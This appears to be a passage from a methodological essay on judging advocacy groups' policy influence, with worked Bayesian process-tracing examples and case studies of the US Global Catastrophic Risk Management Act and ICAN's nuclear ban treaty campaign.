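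Now suppose that, instead of the letter, the evaluator finds a draft that shows the think tank's distinctive clause being added to the review's terms of reference. Drafts seldom survive, so the probability of finding this is 0.2 if the work was needed and 0.02 if it wasn't. The ratio is 10, which raises the probability that the work was needed from 30% to about 81%.

In a third version, the evaluator searches thoroughly and finds no contact between the think tank and the government before the decision. That result has a probability of 0.05 if the work was needed and 0.5 if it wasn't. The ratio is 0.1, so the probability that the work was needed falls from 30% to about 4%.

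The same figures also give the effect of the opposite result in each search.

| Evidence sought | Probability that the work was needed, if found | Probability that the work was needed, if not found |
|---|---|---|
| Thank-you letter | 39% | 10% |
| Distinctive clause entering a draft | 81% | 26% |
| Contact before the decision | 45% | 4% |

The clause is a smoking gun test, because finding it would make the think tank's influence much more likely, while not finding it would make that influence only slightly less likely. Contact before the decision is a hoop test. The letter is weak evidence of influence, but its absence would be fairly strong evidence against it, because these figures are based on the assumption that officials nearly always thank people whose help they needed. Advocates who show funders their thank-you letters are therefore offering only weak evidence.

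The evaluator should also check what "needed" means here. If officials had already settled on a review and merely liked the think tank's phrasing, the clause could have entered the draft even though the work was unnecessary. An evaluator who thinks the clause would appear in 10% of cases where the work was unnecessary, rather than 2%, should be 46% confident that the work was needed, rather than 81%. The draft would still be good evidence that the think tank contributed to the wording.

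### A smoking gun with a doubtful date

The Ghanaian example is less certain than it looks. Oxfam GB later told its British government funder, in *Oxfam's DFID General PPA Year Four Annual Review* (2016), that the campaign had contributed to a cut in the official coverage figure from 67% to 34%. The obvious rival explanation is that officials were revising the figure anyway. Punton and Welle thought the Geneva statement made this very unlikely.

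However, a World Bank study of the insurance scheme dates the change to 2010, when the authorities stopped reporting a cumulative total of members and began counting only those with valid cards. The coalition published its report, *Achieving a Shared Goal*, in March 2011. If officials had adopted the new method by then, the campaign's claim fails a hoop test, whatever a delegate said afterwards. The order of events is uncertain, because officials may have compiled the 2010 figures in 2011, after reading the report.

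The figures also don't show whether the campaign prompted the government's calculation. The coalition thought that true coverage might be as low as 18%, and the government arrived at 34%, so officials did not simply adopt the campaigners' number. But officials had the membership records and would probably have calculated their own figure even if the campaign had shamed them into acting.

The news site MyJoyOnline opened its story about Geneva with a milder concession, that the report had been "useful input" into the government's own assessment. Delegates at a health-access conference also had some reason to be gracious to health campaigners. The best remaining evidence would be the authority's dated instruction to change its method. Until someone produces that, the statement is evidence of a contribution, but it is a weaker smoking gun than Punton and Welle judged it to be.

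### Oxfam's climate campaign in South Africa

Oxfam picked its South African climate advocacy programme at random for review and commissioned two outside evaluators. In *South Africa Climate Change Advocacy Programme Impact Assessment*, Jack and McKenzie (2012) used process tracing to examine the programme's work from late 2010 to December 2011, when South Africa hosted the UN climate conference in Durban. They assessed four outcomes that Oxfam had written down by March 2011.

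The first was a strong, funded national plan for adapting to climate change. The government's White Paper on climate policy included such a plan and mentioned women and small-scale producers, as Oxfam had wanted, but allocated no clear funding. Jack and McKenzie found wording from at least one of Oxfam's submissions in the published text. Oxfam's protocol calls this kind of evidence a "signature", because it points unmistakably to one cause. The government's lead drafter also described Oxfam's participation as vocal and strong.

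The main rival explanation was that other participants had shaped the White Paper. The government had consulted very widely, and Jack and McKenzie thought decision-makers might have given South African organisations more weight than an international charity. They concluded that Oxfam had made a "notable contribution" as one of many contributors. The copied wording supports that conclusion, but it can't show whether the White Paper would have covered women and small producers without Oxfam. To find out, an evaluator would need the other submissions and any drafts that predate Oxfam's submission.

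The other verdicts were more mixed. One outcome combined an inclusive conference, a fair and legally binding deal, and South African leadership on finance. Jack and McKenzie found that Oxfam had influenced the South African presidency of the conference, but said that the outcome was too badly stated to evaluate clearly. Oxfam had also helped to mobilise the public, alongside several other significant contributors. The last outcome was African people and organisations speaking for themselves. Oxfam was a major supporter of two networks that did this, but the evaluators judged that both would have been active at the conference without it. Oxfam's money may still have let more people attend.

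Oxfam soon dropped the reservations from its reporting. In the 2016 review for its funder, Oxfam GB listed the copied wording among its "notable results" and did not mention the many other contributors.

### The World Bank's case

Beach and Raimondo give the example of a middle-income country, which they don't name because the subject was sensitive. World Bank evaluators wanted to know whether one of the Bank's diagnostic reports, and four years of discussions around it, had influenced the country's reforms. They broke the process into episodes. In the first, the country ranked unexpectedly well against its neighbours in Bank data, which led the authorities to ask for a diagnosis of its economic model. Bank staff then cultivated sympathetic officials and revised the report to avoid political red lines. Finally, some of the report's ideas appeared in the government's reform plan.

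A domestic think tank had also written a report for the government and reached similar conclusions. Early evidence suggested that the think tank might have mattered more than the Bank. The evaluators compared successive drafts to see who had introduced each idea and when. Many ideas in the Bank's early drafts were missing from the think tank's earlier work but appeared in its later report. Bank staff had been meeting the think tank about once a month. The evaluators concluded that the Bank had influenced the government partly through the think tank, so the two explanations were not really rivals.

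The strongest piece of evidence was a speech in which the head of state cited the Bank to justify a change of direction and described specific problems the Bank had identified. Citing the Bank was politically risky because the country disliked foreign interference, and the evaluators had not expected it. This made the speech stronger evidence than many such citations, because politicians often cite outsiders to support what they already want to do.

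The evaluators judged that the process had "very probably" worked as they described, which means about 80% on their scale. That seems somewhat generous. They never managed to interview the national officials. Staff at the Bank supplied most of the direct testimony, several years after the events, and the think tank sent only a short and mostly vague written reply. The comparison of drafts is better evidence, although it can't rule out that the think tank's staff first raised some of the ideas in a meeting and the Bank wrote them down.

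The verdict expresses 80% confidence that the Bank's ideas reached the reform plan by a particular route, not an 80% probability that the reforms would have failed without them. The International Institute for Environment and Development's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* warns that the method can show how a cause produced an effect but can't estimate an intervention's net effect.

### Whose probabilities?

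Evaluators can't look up the probability that a ministry would copy a clause from a paper it didn't need, so they have to estimate it. Punton and Welle admit that one researcher may see a straw in the wind where another sees a smoking gun. Evaluators also differ in how likely they think an explanation is before they see the evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 10, an evaluator who began at 10% ends at about 53%, and one who began at 50% ends at about 91%.

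One response is to state the judgments openly so that others can challenge them. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017), in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, reworked the Ghanaian case into a formal Bayesian method called contribution tracing. It gives evaluators explicit criteria for collecting evidence and measuring their confidence, and aims to reduce their tendency to notice only evidence that supports their preferred explanation. In EBA (2021), a report for Sweden's Expert Group for Aid Studies, Befani says the approach grew out of that case and a later evaluation of policy influence. She also credits John Mayne with seeing what it shared with contribution analysis, which builds and challenges a step-by-step account of how an activity helped to cause an outcome. Later work matched verbal descriptions of confidence to ranges of probability, so that evaluators do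 not have to claim to know an exact figure.

Beach and Raimondo accept the Bayesian logic but advise against putting numbers in most final reports, unless evaluators can meaningfully quantify the chances of finding each piece of evidence. They prefer phrases such as "probably" and "very probably", on a scale adapted from a 1968 CIA report. The Centre for Development Impact's *Process Tracing Innovations in Practice* (2023) compares three versions of process tracing and recommends a "middle path" of evidence tests and scoring guides.

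The calculation is most useful as a check on the evaluator's own reasoning. In the invented case, the result depends mostly on how often officials borrow wording from papers they don't need. Two evaluators who reach different verdicts can find that they disagree about this frequency, then look at other reviews to see how often it happens. It would be a mistake to report the 81% to a donor as a measurement.

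### Writing predictions down first

An evaluator who reads the documents before deciding what would count as proof of influence will usually find something that seems to qualify. Suppose a think tank's paper contains fifty recommendations, and each has a 2% chance of appearing in the government's text by coincidence. If the coincidences are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear. An evaluator who named a single recommendation in advance and then found it would therefore have much better evidence than one who searched for all fifty and reported a match.

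Punton and Welle therefore pass on the advice to specify tests before collecting data. CARE International's *Piloting the Contribution Tracing approach for impact evaluation* (2017) describes a trial on an accountability project in Ghana, in which CARE's team began by agreeing on a testable claim. A dated list of predictions takes very little effort to write, and a colleague who supports a rival explanation can add to it.

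The rule has limits, because evaluators can't foresee every useful document. Beach and Raimondo expect the first theory to be wrong in places, and theirs changed when they learned how closely the Bank and the think tank had worked together. Revising a theory is reasonable, but the evidence that prompted the revision can't independently test the revised theory. The evaluator needs to make new predictions from it and check them against documents or people not yet consulted.

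### Evidence that comes from one source

Evaluators can multiply likelihood ratios only when, under each explanation being tested, one piece of evidence doesn't make another more likely. If five officials praise the think tank and each one's praise has a ratio of 1.5, the probability rises from 30% to about 76%, provided they formed their views separately. If all five are repeating what one colleague told them, their praise counts as a single endorsement and raises the probability to only 39%.

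Beach and Raimondo advise evaluators to treat sources as independent only after showing that they could not have influenced each other. When evidence overlaps, the evaluator can ask how likely the second item would be given the first. Once an official has praised the paper in an interview, a letter of praise from the same official adds almost no information. Records from separate sources, such as a finance ministry's objections and a rival group's notes of a meeting, are more likely to add some.

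### Explanations that are both true

The floods and the paper could both have been necessary. An evaluator who treats them as competitors will wrongly count every sign that the floods mattered as evidence against the paper. The calculation above avoids this by comparing "the work was needed" with "the work was not needed", which can't both be true. To assess the floods too, the evaluator can split the possibilities into four: only the paper was needed, only the floods were, both were, or neither was. Proof that the floods alarmed the minister then counts against "only the paper" and "neither", but does little to separate "only the floods" from "both". A record of the minister refusing a review after the floods and agreeing after reading the paper would favour "both".

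Under Oxfam's protocol, more than one explanation can be true, and evaluators estimate how much influence each had. The protocol provides a scoring key but no formula, so a label such as "important" still depends on the evaluator's judgment.

### Missing records

Finding no contact between the think tank and the government is strong evidence that the think tank's work wasn't needed only if a search would probably have found any contact that occurred. If officials did most of their business by phone, the evaluator might find no contact 40% of the time when the work was needed and 70% of the time when it wasn't. The probability that the work was needed would then fall from 30% to about 20%, instead of to 4%. An evaluator should therefore write down where the records ought to be, and how complete they are, before treating missing records as evidence.

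When direct records of a step are unavailable, Beach and Raimondo suggest looking for indirect traces of it, or for strong evidence of the steps immediately before and after it. For a law such as the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, successive versions of the bill might help fill gaps left by private conversations.

Evaluators sometimes leave the gap deliberately. Oxfam's protocol warns that questioning a campaign's targets may damage the campaign, and it puts the campaign's needs ahead of the evaluation's. That is sensible for a campaigner, but it means evaluators may never question the people best placed to contradict the story. The protocol asks evaluators to explain whom they left out and how much this weakens their findings.

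### Testing only the successes

Process tracing normally starts from an outcome that has happened, and advocates offer their best ones. Beach and Raimondo say that they chose their case as a likely success. Such a case can show that a kind of influence is possible, but not how common it is. If a group makes twenty requests and governments adopt three, each with an 81% probability that the group's work was needed, its expected number of successes is about 2.4 out of twenty. A donor who sees only the three adopted requests will think the group nearly always succeeds.

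Oxfam has done more than most organisations to deal with this. *How are effectiveness reviews carried out?* explains that Oxfam has picked mature projects at random for evaluation since 2011. Oxfam GB later compared 24 reviews of its work on policy, governance and citizens' voice, and Green's *Evaluating the Evaluations* (2023) discusses a study of 67 reviews across the charity's work. Catastrophic-risk groups usually have too few campaigns for a useful random sample, but a funder could draw one from all its grantees. It could also ask each group to list its requests at the start of the year and let an outsider choose which to trace.

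## Who caused the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became US law on 23 December 2022. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess the risk of global catastrophes and plan how to keep the population fed, sheltered and safe in a disaster. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a research and advocacy group for Spanish-speaking countries, celebrated it as the first time a nation had analysed such risks in detail. The group made no claim about who got the Act passed. Official documents show fairly well how it passed, but much less about whose idea it was.

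### From bill to law

Senator Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, introduced the bill on 23 June 2022 with Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat. Peters chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, which handled the bill, and Portman was the committee's senior Republican. According to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, a House version followed on 28 July. Its sponsors were Michael McCaul, a Republican, and Dina Titus, a Democrat.

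On 3 August the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs approved a revised text by voice vote. Its report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), credits the revision to Portman and Senator Alex Padilla, with technical drafting help from government agencies.

The bill got no further on its own than the Senate's calendar, which it joined on 13 December when the committee formally reported it (ProPublica, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*). An amendment to the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for six decades, had already been filed on behalf of its sponsors, Peters and Portman, on 11 October (Congressional Record, 2022). Their catastrophic-risk text was one of fifteen subtitles in the amendment's package of homeland security and government business. Others dealt with satellite cybersecurity,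 electric vehicles in the federal fleet and security at places of worship. Congress enacted a further revised version of the catastrophic-risk text in December as part of the defence act.

The committee's report came out ten days before the Act became law, but it describes an interagency committee that the sponsors had dropped in October. An evaluator who relied on the report, or on the last version of the Senate bill, would credit the Act's supporters with provisions that never became law.

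### What changed between June and December

The table compares the bill as introduced in the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) with the law as it appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. The last column shows whether each main change first appeared in the committee's revision ("August"), the sponsors' amendment ("October") or the enacted text ("December").

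| Subject | Introduced in June 2022 | Enacted in December 2022 | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | The President, supported by an interagency committee set up within 90 days | The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, coordinating with other agencies | October |
| Risk assessment | One report within a year | A report within a year, then every ten years | August |
| Forecast of whether risk will rise or fall | Next 30 years | Next 10 years | December |
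| Review of intelligence and early warning | Required | Absent | December |
| Plans to keep the government running | A report on their adequacy, within 180 days of the assessment | Absent | October |
| Strategy for protecting civilians | A separate strategy within a year | An annex to each federal interagency operational plan, with no deadline | August |
| Implementation plan | Within 90 days of the strategy | Absent | August |
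| National exercise | Within a year of the implementation plan | Within a year of the annex | August |
| Outside experts | Must include experts from non-governmental, academic and private institutions | Experts on each listed threat, with no mention of where they work | December |
| Publication | Unclassified assessment and public strategy, with optional classified annexes | No requirement | October |

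The interagency committee was the largest loss. A senior representative of the President would have chaired it jointly with a FEMA deputy, and its members would have included representatives of the national security adviser and the Director of National Intelligence. The enacted law has a similar list of agencies, but only for the Secretary and FEMA to coordinate with. A clause in the U.S. Code limits the Secretary's new authority to coordinating and facilitating the required assessments and reports, so the Secretary can't use the Act to compel another agency, such as the Pentagon, to help. The Act also authorises no money.

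One change strengthened the bill by requiring the assessment to be repeated every ten years, since a single report is easy to forget. The drafters also removed the word "destroy" from the definition of global catastrophic risk, leaving events that would significantly harm or set back civilization. That probably has no practical effect, because anything that destroyed civilization would also harm it.

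The successive texts show when each provision was removed, but not who wanted it removed. The text that senators approved on 3 August still included the interagency committee, but the amendment of 11 October did not, so the sponsors had given it up before the final negotiations. They may have done so because the White House disliked being told how to organise itself, or because a smaller bill was easier to fit into the defence act. Between October and December, the Federal Reserve was removed from the list of agencies, and the financial sector was removed from the list of systems that planners should assume might fail. The review of intelligence and early warning was also cut. Objections from the congressional committees that oversee banking and intelligence could explain these cuts, but this is only a guess, because the Treasury stayed on the list of agencies.

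### What the government has done since

The Act gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) until 23 December 2023 to send Congress its first assessment. DHS and FEMA sought help from a research centre that the RAND Corporation runs for the department. RAND announced the results in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on 31 October 2024, about ten months after the deadline.

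*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the unclassified literature on AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The researchers concluded that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably continue to increase over the next decade, mostly because of human activity. The evidence varied greatly between hazards. They estimated from geological records that a supervolcano erupts about once in 15,000 years, but published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80%. They called the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe deeply uncertain.

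RAND's work covers only part of what the Act requires. Willis and colleagues describe it as support for the Act's "initial requirements" and note that the results do not necessarily reflect DHS's official opinion. Their list of tasks omits an expert estimate of cumulative catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, the first item that the U.S. Code requires in the department's report. DHS could have added that estimate in its own report to Congress.

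Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*, a review of the charity's own grants, describes RAND's assessment as the basis for that DHS report. As of December 2026, official sources confirm RAND's assessment, but it is unclear whether DHS has delivered its own report, written the annexes or held the exercise. DHS may have acted without leaving public evidence, because Congress had removed the requirements to publish.

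DHS could also leave the annexes and the exercise undone for years without missing a deadline, because the Act sets no due date for the annexes and the one-year deadline for the exercise starts only when DHS has added them. RAND's advice may add to the delay. Willis and colleagues recommend developing plans and strategies when an assessment has adequate evidence behind it, and they found little evidence on AI or engineered pandemics.

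### Congress, the pandemic and the defence bill

The strongest evidence in the public record is for Portman and Peters as the cause. They introduced the bill, put it into their defence amendment and, as their parties' leaders on the committee, had a great deal of control over whether it advanced. Portman was also due to leave the Senate in January 2023, which gave him a reason to look for a fast way to pass it. Without them, the Act probably would not have passed that year.

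Their sponsorship doesn't show where the idea came from, since senators often take up proposals from staff, agencies or outside groups. Staff probably did most of the drafting. The committee's report lists Christopher Mulkins and Clyde Hicks as the two parties' directors of homeland security, but doesn't identify who wrote the bill. It credits Portman with the revision that the committee adopted on 3 August, but doesn't list him among the senators present that day. Staff may therefore have handled the revision at the meeting, though the attendance list is only weak evidence of this.

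COVID-19 was at least part of the sponsors' public case. In the committee's press release, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared for Catastrophic Risks*, Portman argued that the pandemic had revealed deadly risks that the country was unprepared for. By then COVID-19 had killed more than a million Americans, so it could easily explain why a bill about neglected disasters drew support from both parties. It explains the bill's contents less well. A government reacting only to a pandemic would probably write a pandemic law, but someone also added asteroids, supervolcanoes and emerging technology to this one.

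A government source could account for much of that breadth. In March 2021 the National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for US intelligence agencies, published *Global Trends 2040*. According to Willis and colleagues, it was the first report in its series, which dates from the late 1990s, to describe existential risk. The Senate committee cited the report when explaining why the bill was needed. The Council had warned of "runaway AI", and Portman spoke of "runaway uses of emerging technology like artificial intelligence". The shared word may point to a link, though many people use "runaway" about AI. If the staff got the idea from the Council, they could have done so without advocates approaching them. Catastrophic-risk researchers could still have contributed indirectly, by influencing what the Council's analysts read.

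The proposal became law through the defence bill, but that doesn't explain why anyone proposed it. Being included in the defence bill probably mattered more than any endorsement, because most bills never become law and the committee reported the proposal's own bill on 13 December, about three weeks before the Congress ended and all unfinished bills lapsed. The proposal did have some advantages of its own, since the committee had passed it without a recorded vote and the Congressional Budget Office expected it to have no effect on direct spending. A later Congress might have passed it as a separate law, but the record of 2022 doesn't settle that.

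### Outside experts and advocates

The committee confirmed only that government agencies had advised on the text, and didn't name them. In an op-ed for the news site Breaking Defense, former members of Congress Brad Carson and Mike Rogers urged Congress to pass the bill that year. Carson had also been an under secretary of the Army, and Rogers had chaired the House intelligence committee. They argued that NASA, the health department and the Pentagon each watched for their own kind of disaster, and that nobody had ever assessed the risks together.

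Their op-ed appeared just after the House bill, so it can't have prompted either bill, though it could have helped with passage. They described two steps as critical, the risk assessment and the review of continuity plans for keeping the government running in a catastrophe. Congress kept the assessment and dropped the review. The Federation of American Scientists got less of what it wanted, because Congress also dropped the interagency task force it had backed. Either might still have made some legislators more willing to accept the bill, but their support for a provision did not guarantee that it would survive the negotiations.

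The federation also got the bill's name wrong, calling it the Global Catastrophic Risk Preparedness Act. That is almost no evidence that the federation's writer had little to do with drafting the bill, because the senators also got the name wrong in their own press release, calling it the Global Catastrophic Risk Mitigation Act.

One catastrophic-risk group appears in the official explanation of the bill. The committee's report cites a 2021 publication by the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, for its list of current risks. This is better evidence of influence than a public endorsement, because it shows that committee staff used the foundation's work. But it is weak evidence about the bill's origin, since the committee published the report almost six months after the sponsors introduced the bill, and staff could easily have looked for supporting references once the text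 was finished.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small research group, may have contributed to the Act through Jared Brown, who worked for both. In *GCRI Welcomes Special Advisor Jared Brown*, Baum announced that Brown would help with outreach to the US government while also advising the Future of Life Institute. Brown had recently left the Congressional Research Service, where he analysed emergency management and homeland security policy. *Jared Brown*, a biography from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists him as the Future of Life Institute's director of US and international policy and describes active advocacy with policymakers and formal advice on draft policy.

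Brown knew both the subject and the government processes that the Act uses. The August revision moved the civilian strategy into FEMA's operational plans, a change that an emergency-management specialist would be likely to think of. But the committee had its own homeland security specialists, and agencies had helped with that revision, so the change would have been about as likely without Brown. Neither Baum's announcement nor the CNAS biography mentions the Act. It is unclear whether Brown or either institute worked on the bill, but his expertise is a reason to ask him.

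### Work that came after the law

Global Shield's documented work on the Act came after it passed. In September 2024 Global Shield, whose launch Founders Pledge had helped to fund, held a summit on global catastrophic risk. Founders Pledge reports that members of Congress and representatives of FEMA and RAND met there to discuss how to implement the Act. The summit took place 21 months after enactment, so it can't have helped to pass the law. Founders Pledge says its grant allowed an existing team to continue its work, so individual members may have worked on the bill earlier, but that would need its own evidence.

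The summit didn't prompt RAND's assessment either, although RAND published it a few weeks afterwards. DHS ordered the assessment under task order 70RSAT23FR0000099, and the "23" in such numbers stands for fiscal year 2023, which ended that September. DHS had therefore commissioned RAND at least a year before the summit. Global Shield could still have affected how many people in Congress noticed the findings, or what they asked DHS to do next.

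A second claim is more promising. Founders Pledge also credits Global Shield with working with Congress to mandate a new review of whether federal continuity-of-operations plans are adequate. The sponsors had asked for a very similar review in 2022 and then dropped it. If Global Shield revived the failed provision after its main sponsor had left the Senate, the group may have made a large difference. But congressional staff may still have had the 2022 wording and reused it. Founders Pledge gives no date or bill number for the new mandate, and it has an interest in its grantee's success. An evaluator would need to find the new provision, compare it with the 2022 text and ask its sponsor's staff who proposed reviving it.

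### The verdict on the Act

The Act passed in 2022 as part of the defence bill, and very probably would not have passed that year without Portman, Peters and their staff. COVID-19 probably made the proposal easier to support. Government agencies influenced the wording to an unknown extent. Catastrophic-risk advocates may have contributed, most plausibly before June 2022 or during the revisions that summer. The evidence is too weak to give any named group a share of the credit or to estimate how much it raised the chance of passage.

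The easiest way to improve on that verdict is to check the lobbying reports that organisations filed for 2022, which usually list bills by number. If the Future of Life Institute reported lobbying on S. 4488, the Senate bill, this would confirm that it tried to influence the bill, though not that it succeeded. A draft from an outside group, dated before 23 June 2022 and containing the bill's distinctive provisions, would be nearly conclusive evidence that the group contributed to the text.

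Mulkins, Hicks and Brown are the obvious people to interview, starting with who proposed the bill. If the staff had already decided to write it when advocates first contacted them, the advocates at most improved the text or helped it advance. If the staff had no such plan until an outside group suggested it, that group would have a strong claim to have started the process. The comments that the White House and agencies sent the sponsors between August and October 2022 could also show who removed the interagency committee, and whether any advocate tried to save it.

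## Building a contribution story and trying to break it

On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted at the United Nations to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans its members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use these weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. Three months later the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of several hundred organisations, won the Nobel Peace Prize, partly for its work to achieve the treaty. But the Red Cross had also called for a treaty, and Austria and Mexico had led much of the diplomacy.

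Since these groups worked together, it would make little sense to treat them as rival explanations. Contribution analysis suits cases like this, in which an advocate was one cause among many. According to Nielsen and Lemire (2026), in *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*, John Mayne first proposed it in 1999 to get more out of routine performance data, and only later turned it into an evaluation method. In ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*, a brief from 2008, Mayne set out six steps:

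1. Set the causal question.
2. Draw the theory of change, including the assumptions behind each link and the risks to it.
3. Gather the existing evidence for each link.
4. Write the contribution story and look for its weak points.
5. Collect more evidence where the story is weak.
6. Revise the story, and go back to step 4 if it still isn't convincing.

### Causes that work as a package

Mayne's idea of a contributing cause comes from philosophy. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, discussed a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit could not have burned the house down by itself, and a fire could have started another way, such as from an overturned stove. But the short circuit, the flammable material nearby and the lack of a sprinkler were together enough to cause the fire, and the other two would not have been enough without the short circuit. Philosophers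 call such a cause an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

*Making causal claims* (Mayne, 2012) applied the idea to evaluation. A programme makes a difference if it was part of a package of causes that was sufficient for the result and would not have been sufficient without it. By this definition, a programme can contribute even to an overdetermined outcome, where a second package would have produced the same result.

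Contribution analysis involves a limited counterfactual argument, although Nielsen and Lemire quote Mayne as saying it involves none. To decide whether ICAN was necessary to the package, an evaluator has to ask whether the other parts would have been enough without it. This question is narrower than whether there would have been a treaty at all, because it ignores other packages that might have produced the treaty instead. Mayne's position shifted over the years, as Palenberg (2023) describes in *Causal Claims in Contribution Analysis*.

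### The question and the chain of events

Mayne warned that when many factors were at work, the question of how much a programme caused an outcome may have no meaningful answer. A better question for this case is whether we can reasonably conclude that ICAN made a difference to the adoption of the treaty in 2017, and if so, how. Whether the treaty has affected nuclear arsenals is a separate question.

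The first step also includes checking whether the group could plausibly have mattered, since there is little point in continuing if it was too small. It was at least possible for ICAN to make an important contribution. It had only a small office in Geneva, but it had partners in about a hundred countries and needed votes from governments that mostly disliked nuclear weapons already.

The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) recommends building the theory of change by first working out how the change happened, then adding the part played by the group under evaluation. That order makes it harder to write a history centred on the group. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, traces the treaty banning nuclear weapons to a growing discussion of what any use of them would do to people. In April 2010 the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross told diplomats that the era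 of nuclear weapons had to end. A month later the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the older agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, expressed deep concern about the humanitarian consequences of using them. In 2011 the wider Red Cross and Red Crescent movement called for a binding agreement to prohibit and eliminate nuclear weapons.

Norway hosted the first intergovernmental conference on these consequences in March 2013, and Mexico and Austria each hosted another in 2014. The Mexican chair called for a diplomatic process leading to a legally binding instrument. Austria closed the third conference with a pledge to fill the "legal gap" in the rules on nuclear weapons, and more than 120 states eventually joined the pledge. In 2016 a UN working group recommended negotiations by 68 votes to 22. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa then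 sponsored the General Assembly resolution that opened the negotiations.

In this chain, ICAN argued that willing states should ban nuclear weapons without waiting for the nuclear-armed ones. It also organised the civil society side of the conferences and lobbied governments. Its plan depended on enough governments acting against the wishes of the major powers. There was a real risk that they wouldn't, because the United States urged its NATO allies in October 2016 to vote against the negotiations.

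### How strong each link is

Mayne calls a link strong if it has good evidence, sound logic, low risk or wide acceptance. The table rates the main links in this case.

| Link | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Red Cross helped to make humanitarian harm a diplomatic subject | The 2010 speech, followed a month later by similar language from NPT members | Some governments, including Switzerland, were already pressing for that language | Fairly strong |
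| The conferences turned concern into a demand for new law | The Mexican chair's conclusion and the Austrian pledge, both dated and public | Many states that joined the pledge had long favoured abolition | Fairly strong |
| ICAN persuaded governments to pursue a ban without the nuclear-armed states | Campaigners argued for this publicly before governments adopted it | Diplomats could have reached the same idea themselves | Moderate |
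| Austria, Mexico and their partners secured the negotiations | Sponsorship of the resolution and recorded votes | Almost none, though other states might have replaced any one sponsor | Strong |
| The treaty led nuclear-armed states to change their policies | Very little | Arsenals and spending are growing | Unsupported |

The evidence is therefore strongest for steps that governments took in public and weaker for how campaigners influenced them. Mayne expects this pattern. He distinguishes what a programme controls, such as its publications, from the people it can influence directly and the later results it can influence only indirectly. ICAN controlled its briefings and could influence diplomats. It could influence a nuclear-armed government only through the treaty and then through that government's own politics.

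### Trying to break the story

The most serious challenge is that the treaty came mainly from the frustration of states without nuclear weapons, which had waited decades for the nuclear powers to disarm. Nick Ritchie and Kjølv Egeland's "The diplomacy of resistance" (2018) presents the ban as these states' resistance to an order dominated by the nuclear powers. Rebecca Davis Gibbons's 2018 article on the "humanitarian turn" in disarmament puts more weight on how governments and campaigners recast nuclear weapons as a humanitarian problem.

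Both accounts are probably right. Most of these states had favoured abolition for decades without negotiating a ban, so their support for abolition can't explain why the ban came in 2017. But their frustration was growing, and an NPT review conference collapsed in 2015, just before the decisive votes. Frustration explains why so many governments were willing to defy the nuclear powers, and the humanitarian campaign helps explain why they chose a ban instead of another disarmament proposal. Frustration looks more like an influencing factor, which works alongside the advocate, than an alternative explanation, which would replace the advocate as the cause. Nielsen and Lemire recommend separating the two.

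Another possibility is that governments were using the campaign. Norway gave ICAN money and made it the civil society partner for the first conference, so influence ran in both directions. But Norway elected a new government later in 2013, lost interest in the process and voted against opening negotiations in 2016, while the campaign and the other governments carried on. This counts against the idea that ICAN was merely a tool of Norway, and it shows that Norway's continued support wasn't necessary to the package, although the first conference may have been.

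The Red Cross's influence is harder to separate from ICAN's. The Red Cross had better access to many governments and a reputation for neutrality, and it had called for a binding agreement before the conferences began. ICAN's most distinctive contribution was its insistence on a ban that could go ahead without the nuclear-armed states. If diplomats in Vienna or Mexico City had already settled on that approach before campaigners proposed it, ICAN only built support for their decision.

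The clearest evidence of campaigners changing a government's behaviour comes from the Netherlands. PAX, a Dutch peace group and ICAN partner, joined the Dutch Red Cross and a bank in collecting more than 40,000 signatures for a national ban on nuclear weapons. The petition forced a parliamentary debate, after which parliament pressed the government to take part in international talks. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend the negotiations, and it cast the only vote against the treaty. The petition probably helped get the Dutch to the talks, but it did not obviously contribute to the treaty's adoption.

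### Collecting more evidence and revising the story

The fifth step is to spend effort where it could change the conclusion. Here that means finding out when Austrian and Mexican officials first considered a ban without the nuclear powers, and where they got the idea. Internal memos from 2012 to 2014 and drafts of the Mexican chair's summary would help most. French, American and Australian officials opposed the treaty and watched the campaign closely, so they might also have useful records.

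The published insider accounts don't settle this. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who organised the Vienna conference, wrote a 2021 book on how the treaty came about, in which he describes a partnership between governments, international organisations and civil society. He knows the diplomacy unusually well, but he was also the campaign's ally. ICAN's *TPNW First Review Conference* also shares the credit, describing a coalition of nations, civil society organisations and international institutions. The treaty's preamble recognises the work of the Red Cross, non-governmental organisations and survivors, but doesn't name ICAN. Mayne argued in a 2019 article that stakeholders' opinions of a contribution should not be central to the conclusion. That applies to the Nobel committee's opinion too, since the committee had no better access to Austrian or Mexican memos than anyone else.

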